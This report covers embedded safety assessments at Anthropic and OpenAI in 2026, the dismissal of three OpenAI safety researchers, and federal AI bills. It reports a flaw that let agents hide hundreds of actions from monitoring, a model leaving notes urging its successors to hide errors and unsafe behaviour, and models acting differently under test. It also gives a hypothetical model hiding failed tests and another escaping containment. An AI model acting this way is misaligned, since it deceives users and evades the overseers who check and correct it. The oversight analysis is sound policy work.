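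Assessors still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). The exclusion of architecture causes the most difficulty for safety work. Researchers often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out, and some new designs might let models reason for longer while writing down less. Assessors who cannot examine the design will find it harder to judge how long this monitoring will keep working.

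Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. In February Holden Karnofsky worried about giving an outside reviewer this much power to criticise the company, but eight months later Anthropic accepted much of that risk.

Anthropic has accepted the risk only with METR so far. It is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only assessor in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier will see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August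 risk report. "Without editorial control" fairly describes METR's terms, apart from the redactions, but not SecureBio's. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR stay. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions can end its access, but it cannot threaten METR's income. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free use of their models. METR also reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

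METR's review of Anthropic's work on automated AI research, published on 5 November, is an early example of what such access can produce. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the assessors seem to have changed their minds because of evidence they saw inside the company.

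Ajeya Cotra of METR then compared the findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. To her, Anthropic's models appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Amodei had promised something close to this kind of outside check on whether a company was meeting its own commitments. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learned that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, but they could not examine its reasoning. Cotra wrote that the investigation had taken a few months, so part of it must have preceded the October announcement.

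### Outsiders at OpenAI before the contracts

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since launching GPT-4. Assessors can do this testing remotely. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR accessed the model and its raw reasoning through an online interface and received written answers to a questionnaire.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI let investigators work in its offices. The team was two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, on contract to METR. They initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

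The investigators, who were trying to find out why AI systems had misbehaved, had far more material than three people could read in that time. They wrote in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. More time on site would have let the investigators check more of the agents' work themselves.

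OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the investigators should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, the main technical contact for the investigators, worried that METR would get too little access, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

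Even so, the inquiry's six days of limited access helped create pressure for much broader access. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic shortly before the two pledges, called the report, published on 26 August, "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment".

In a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using,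 but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from this exercise, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose that it had done so. The nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future. METR said one of its employees had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks in March. Both companies had therefore admitted outsiders before September for short projects on one system or incident, but Amodei and Altman had promised broader and longer-lasting access.

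### METR's proposal for an alignment assessment

In July METR outlined how outsiders could investigate an AI system's tendencies after an incident, including which questions to answer and what access they might need. In October it proposed an assessment that would not have to wait for an incident and would aim to find the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. OpenAI described the proposal as "a broad survey of misalignment". METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside a company and used the Hugging Face attack as its example, according to thezvi.

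METR defined the access it wanted more precisely than Amodei or Altman had. Ideally, assessors would have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. An outsider could therefore check the promise by asking what the company's own alignment researchers can use.

A hypothetical example shows why METR wanted so much access. Suppose its researchers suspect that a model hides failed tests from its users. With only an online connection, they can give the model tasks it is likely to fail and check whether it reports the failures. With the training records, they can also look for cases where the model hid a failure and was rewarded. They can then test saved versions of the model from before and after those cases to see when the behavior appeared. If they can also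 run the training code, they can remove the reward and see whether the behavior disappears. Each stage gives stronger evidence about the cause but requires the company to share something it normally guards more closely.

On 14 October METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, and OpenAI did so a month later.

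### The four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. All four study the safety or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI described the agreements in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote at length. The table combines those passages with the assessors' announcements and journalists' reports about the terms.

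| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Systems | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain their effect |
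| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitoring is not yet agreed | Not stated | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | None listed | No specific terms in OpenAI's description |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
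| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs, fixing unwanted behaviour and improving alignment | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings as the work progresses |

METR's assessment covers the largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. A model can learn to cheat the scoring system instead of doing the task, so the largest run is a sensible place to look for problems. METR can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines" in its proposal.

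Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim affects how far the others can be trusted, because if a model can hide its reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts during internal use may only mean that nobody noticed one. The tests also call for caution, since Apollo and OpenAI had already found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that advised its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

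Accounts of OpenAI's control over the results conflict, partly because they confuse what Apollo may see with what it may publish. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, so Mother Jones is right that OpenAI has the final say on much of what Apollo can investigate. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a finished report, including the evidence for a conclusion. Under the published terms, OpenAI has agreed not to use either power merely because the information is unfavourable. But damaging evidence is often confidential too, and the terms do not mention an independent referee to decide why OpenAI wanted to remove it.

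Under an extra rule, Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could perhaps verify this from the system's logs, but if the logs fall outside the models and dates covered by the agreement, it depends on OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report.

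Transluce's restriction is more serious because an assessor that cannot publish results about internal models cannot warn the public about the systems people know least about. Transluce's work may still help OpenAI improve its tests, and the planned second assessment would look at how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire's work is harder to describe as an independent assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does, and the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also noted a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence. Even when a contractor does excellent safety work, someone else still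 has to check whether the customer acts on it.

Apollo's terms do improve on those of the summer exercise, because it can disclose redactions and explain why they matter.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the value of being able to read a model's reasoning, and Balesni had been trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that would hide it.

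OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak wrote that a manager told him verbally he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

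On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They also wrote that they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it. They asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

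OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It did not describe the breach, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company gave no more specific reason. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

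The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account two weeks later. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks of The Information's 1 September article. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Greenblatt. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI said that the use of Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

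Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

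Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the explanations were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. A more ordinary explanation for the timing is the leak inquiry, since one investigation could have turned up several breaches. But nothing made public shows that any of the three leaked a secret. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi also doubted the company because of its record, but accepted that it could have legal or ethical reasons for not explaining more. It has not been established whether OpenAI had good grounds.

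Despite fears that OpenAI would cut off METR, it included METR among the assessors it signed in November. Its answer to the request for clear rules was less welcome. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Staff now know the rule, but an engineer who wants to raise a concern discreetly has little reason to go to Apollo.

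### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

All three former employees see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access to safety information. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised employee-like access. By his account, nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, the three also argued that the programme makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

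They have a dispute with the company and left before it settled the final terms. But Balesni was describing negotiations he had seen, and anyone can compare the published terms with the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, did so and reached a similar conclusion. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

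Staff messages can reveal what a formal document leaves out. A safety report might record that a test took place but not that half the engineers considered it worthless, and an assessor who saw only the report would not know to ask. Slack messages would also expose much that is unrelated to safety, including the model designs that even Anthropic withholds from METR. But OpenAI has used its internal Slack with an outsider before. Korbak said he and Greenblatt exchanged messages there during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could let assessors search selected channels on a device that stays in the building, as its devices did in the summer exercise.

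Nathan Calvin of Encode focused on METR's agreement, which he called "extremely narrow" because the only settled part covers a single training run. The broader test of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Still, Calvin considered the four projects reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step towards broader evaluations with better access.

thezvi identified what may be the largest gap. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded assessor. Apollo, for example, could confirm all four of its claims even if managers had ignored the company's own release procedure. Amodei had put this check in his proposal, and Altman had promised to match Anthropic. thezvi also noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger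 pledge. The four agreements may well satisfy the accord.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. "We expect to deepen these relationships over time," she told NPR. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

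The lack of a standard explains why contracts differ, but not why OpenAI chose such narrow ones. Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, and METR had published a description of the access it wanted. Security is a better justification for narrow terms. Companies worry that assessors could take secrets to a rival, and OpenAI had just investigated a serious leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they obtained nothing sensitive. These are good reasons to control devices and withhold some designs, but weaker reasons to let the company choose which of its employees an assessor may interview.

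OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. The assessors could speak only to approved colleagues, could not read Slack and had to leave after six weeks, unlike an alignment researcher in ordinary employment. The company may still keep the promise later, and thezvi hoped that the pilot would lead to the fuller programme.

### Should assessors accept narrow access?

thezvi argues that people can welcome the four projects and still say plainly that they fall short. OpenAI chose credible groups for useful work when, in his view, no one was forcing it to do anything. If the assessors had refused, the public might have learned nothing about the largest training run or the quality of the company's alignment tests.

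The summer's assessments support accepting limited terms. Two researchers under escort found flaws that OpenAI says it then fixed, and three investigators with six days on site changed the public debate. Access can also grow as a company gains experience with an assessor. METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in October 2025, tested the company's monitoring the following March and had six people inside the company by October 2026. Each project let Anthropic see how METR handled confidential information. OpenAI may need to go through the same process, and Transluce's second assessment already comes with a promise of broader access.

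The case for refusing to sign is that OpenAI gets much of what it wants as soon as a respected assessor signs, because it can then tell customers and officials that independent experts are examining its models. Few of them will read the footnote on scope. Four well-known groups acting together might have obtained more, because OpenAI had promised in the accord to find an outside evaluator and would have struggled to replace all four with equally credible groups. By signing separately, they also accepted different terms, which makes it easier for the next company to point to the weakest. OpenAI says it is sharing its procedures to advance discussion of norms for the whole field, so a restriction that assessors accept as temporary could become normal practice.

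Refusing would have been risky, though, because OpenAI could have hired a less demanding firm and still met the accord's loose terms. Refusing makes more sense when an assessor would have to keep a dangerous finding about an internal model secret, since its involvement may then lend the company more credibility than the work justifies. An assessor that can publish its conclusions and describe every important limit gives the public something useful, even if it sees only part of the company.

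On this reasoning Apollo had good reason to sign, and so did METR if it can publish on similar terms. Transluce had less reason, unless the ban on publishing results about internal models is lifted for its second assessment. Goodfire's project is worth doing, but OpenAI should not count it towards a promise of independent assessment.

thezvi's position also depends on criticism costing the company something. Wiblin believes it does, because AI companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. That fear may restrain OpenAI less if its employees are now nervous about speaking up. Assessors are poorly placed to supply the criticism themselves, since they need the company's consent to continue. METR found a partial way round this by publishing what it wanted before it signed. Calvin and others could then compare the agreement with the proposal, and METR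 did not have to attack a company whose records it was about to examine.

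## Federal bills and Anthropic's draft law

No federal law requires AI companies to admit outside assessors. In 2026, members of both parties wrote bills to set binding federal rules for frontier developers, but none had become law by early December. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill. When the text leaked, some of the harshest criticism came from people who had campaigned for AI regulation.

### Two blocked bills in the Senate

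On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill would have required a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States and let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could only delay action, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

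On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, a Republican objection also blocked a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to require safety reviews. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Congress was already struggling to agree before the accord, which weakens the case that the accord forestalled Warner's bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on 11 September that senators negotiating a bipartisan bill disagreed over how far it should go. Zuckerberg and Johnson had not yet had the dinner conversation that led to the accord. Early on 29 September, hours before the lunch, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bill before the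 November elections. Paul's stated reason for blocking Kennedy's bill was the breadth of the requirement, not the companies' promises. The accord may have made some senators more comfortable with a delay that had already begun.

### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that overrode state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed and wrote that the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. The two representatives introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the largest models to let in outside evaluators and would allow the government to halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

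OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and by the middle of the month it was backing the FRONTIER Act, as Rubio-Licht noted. The bill offered federal rules in place of state ones, which the company had wanted since it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's support may be sincere, but it is hard to know whether it would have backed the same duties without this benefit.

That benefit is federal preemption. Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

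Earlier attempts at preemption offered states nothing in return. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. A statute would avoid that objection because Congress can override state law, which an executive order generally can't do.

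On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. For example, if the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, floor preemption would preserve New York's 72-hour deadline but override California's ordinary 15-day deadline. If the federal law were a ceiling instead, New York could no longer enforce its deadline. The comparison would be harder if a state allowed more time than the federal law but defined incidents more broadly, because somebody would have to decide which law was more protective.

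### What Anthropic proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework and said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Politico later obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft and said it matched the framework.

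The draft would make frontier developers write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would examine each company periodically. The company could pay its evaluator directly as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

The power to stop a model was much narrower. The government would need to foresee an imminent disaster that would kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, to order the halt. No other federal agency or official could independently halt a model's development, deployment or internal use, according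 to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Another clause mentions the power of states to use a "statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action" to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text does not connect this clause to the part that overrides state powers, so read literally, it would let states keep this power. Wiblin found it hard to see why the clause was there unless Anthropic meant to remove the power.

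### A hypothetical request for a stop order

Suppose a developer is using an unreleased model to write its training code. The model has broken out of its test environment twice. An outside evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it will escape for good within a year and cause a disaster that kills thousands of people. Based on the accounts of the draft by Politico, Wiblin and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a request to stop the model would go as follows:

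1. The evaluator decides whether this is an "imminent enumerated risk". Escape from control is on the list of dangers, but a 10% chance over a year may not be imminent. If the evaluator decides that it is, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
2. The Commerce Secretary must personally approve a detailed case that explains how the model could cause the catastrophe and when. The evaluator can describe the two earlier escapes but probably can't say when the next would happen.
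3. The department must show that nothing less restrictive would work. The developer offers to cut the model's internet access, so the department must explain why that would fail.
4. The judge examines the case from scratch and does not defer to the department's view of the technology. The judge must also consider how an order would harm the developer.
5. If the judge grants an order on 1 March, it expires 45 days later, on 15 April. The department must prove the whole case again to renew it. Keeping the model off for a full year would take eight renewals.

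The request could fail even if the evaluator were right about the danger, because evidence that a model may escape does little to show when it would. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the coming year would clearly qualify, since the draft refers to a "present or impending" danger. If the Secretary declined to ask for an order, no other federal official could do so.

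### The objections

Calvin said he became "viscerally angry" while reading the draft and thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objected most to the combination of its parts, which appeared to take away state courts' existing power to order a company to stop endangering people while making the federal replacement very hard to use. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collected Calvin's comments and those of several other critics. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, asked how anyone could watch the attack on Hugging Face and still think a bill conceived in June was sufficient.

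Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, was kinder. He called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other developers had. He preferred some of its terms to those of the FRONTIER Act, including continuing employment for auditors and better access to information. But he considered Anthropic's draft weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He also criticised the lack of licences for auditors, because he expected that without them auditors would compete by offering companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

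Wiblin suggested that Congress could instead leave the power to halt models with the states for now, or let state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, petition the court in Washington. The second option would be a small change to Anthropic's draft and would mean that one reluctant official could not prevent a judge from hearing the case. Wiblin also thought that giving the federal government sole control over AI companies was risky, because it already controls the armed forces and the intelligence services.

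### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that policymakers had asked to see the company's June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He compared preemption with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and pointed out that states would keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. The draft took its threshold for catastrophic harm from California's law.

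Cimino argued that stop orders, which halt a model, are a substantial power and that courts should guard against their abuse. Anthropic has particular reasons to worry about such abuse. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had angered White House staff in 2025 by lobbying against the ban on state AI laws. Export controls stopped access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. Wiblin, who opposed the draft, agreed that hostile officials could use a broad stop-order power to extract political concessions from the company while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere.

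This concern justifies involving a judge, but not every hurdle to getting a court order. Cimino wanted courts to act as urgently as they do over workplace dangers. thezvi replied that under the workplace safety law, an official can obtain a temporary restraining order before the employer receives notice. The same approach would let a court stop a model for a few days and then hear the company's side, which would limit both the danger and the opportunity for abuse. The draft also does little about the threat Anthropic has already experienced, since it would leave export controls in place, according to Cimino.

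thezvi complained that even the Hugging Face attack would not have met the draft's thresholds. The attack would have been far too small to justify a stop order, but Cimino clarified in the statement that developers would have to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Anthropic's June framework had counted a loss of control as an incident only if it caused death or injury, so the company had learned from the summer's events. The draft would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which thezvi called a big improvement on earlier rules.

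Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company is able to shut down its models. He said the company was also working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. He added that it was time to reconsider the thresholds. According to Wiblin, Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but blamed communication. None of the promised revisions would let a state itself halt a model, which was the power Wiblin cared about most.

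### Why a bill needs closer scrutiny than a pledge

A pledge applies only to the companies that sign it, but a federal law would also bind their competitors, including any that have refused to sign anything. This gives a company like Anthropic a good reason to want a law, since it dropped its own promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no equivalent promise. But a company that drafts a bill is also writing rules for everyone else. Anthropic's draft would let every developer choose its own evaluator. Anthropic may trust itself to hire a demanding one, but Bullock asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same.

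A weak pledge also does not change the law. The White House Accord has many gaps, but no state lost any power when six executives signed it, and an advocate can accept it as a start and keep campaigning in California. A weak federal bill with preemption, however, can remove duties that a state has already imposed. Someone could therefore consistently welcome a modest voluntary commitment and oppose a bill that requires more of companies.

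Congress can rewrite a company's bill, but only the company can rewrite its safety framework. Even so, the first draft influences what legislators expect to get. thezvi argued that lawmakers would read the text as what Anthropic was prepared to accept, even if the company privately hoped for more. The public could not see the draft before it leaked. Wiblin complained that this made it very hard for Anthropic's own staff, or anyone else, to object.

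### The essays of 30 November

In a second essay on pacing AI development, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

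Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. The proposal goes well beyond the leaked draft. The government or licensed third parties would test models, and an agency could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described this power as close to a licence to train, because the agency could act without an imminent danger. In the hypothetical case above, the agency would only need to show that the model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Amodei still wanted a defined administrative process so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions.

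Amodei also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to build new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can control. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law. That gap is consistent with his argument that companies need rules that bind their rivals too, but it also means that much of the proposal still depends on Congress. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

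Amodei seems to have moved a long way from the leaked draft, at least on preemption and stop orders. However, the words "primarily" and "in most areas" in his essay leave room for exceptions, and only Anthropic's revised bill will show how large they are. He also said the White House Accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry", which is generous because the accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, not an embedded one.

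A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

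Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and a lower score is better. A single number is convenient, but perplexity does not measure what a model can do with tools or whether it will obey instructions. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also named no role for government. Their proposal would make safeguards a condition of progress, but without a checker or a penalty it is closer to another pledge than to the law Amodei described.

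### Where the bills stand in December 2026

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Mandatory safety reviews | Warner | Blocked on 29 September; Warner has promised to continue |
| Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks | John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Drafted; bipartisan Senate talks stalled in late September |
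| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced in the House; Trahan has outlined floor preemption but not released the full new text |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Under revision |
| Five principles for legislation | Amodei | An outline, not a bill |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will expire. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, according to Parekh. They will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

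Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Technology companies also want a single set of rules. Their trade group, the CCIA, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

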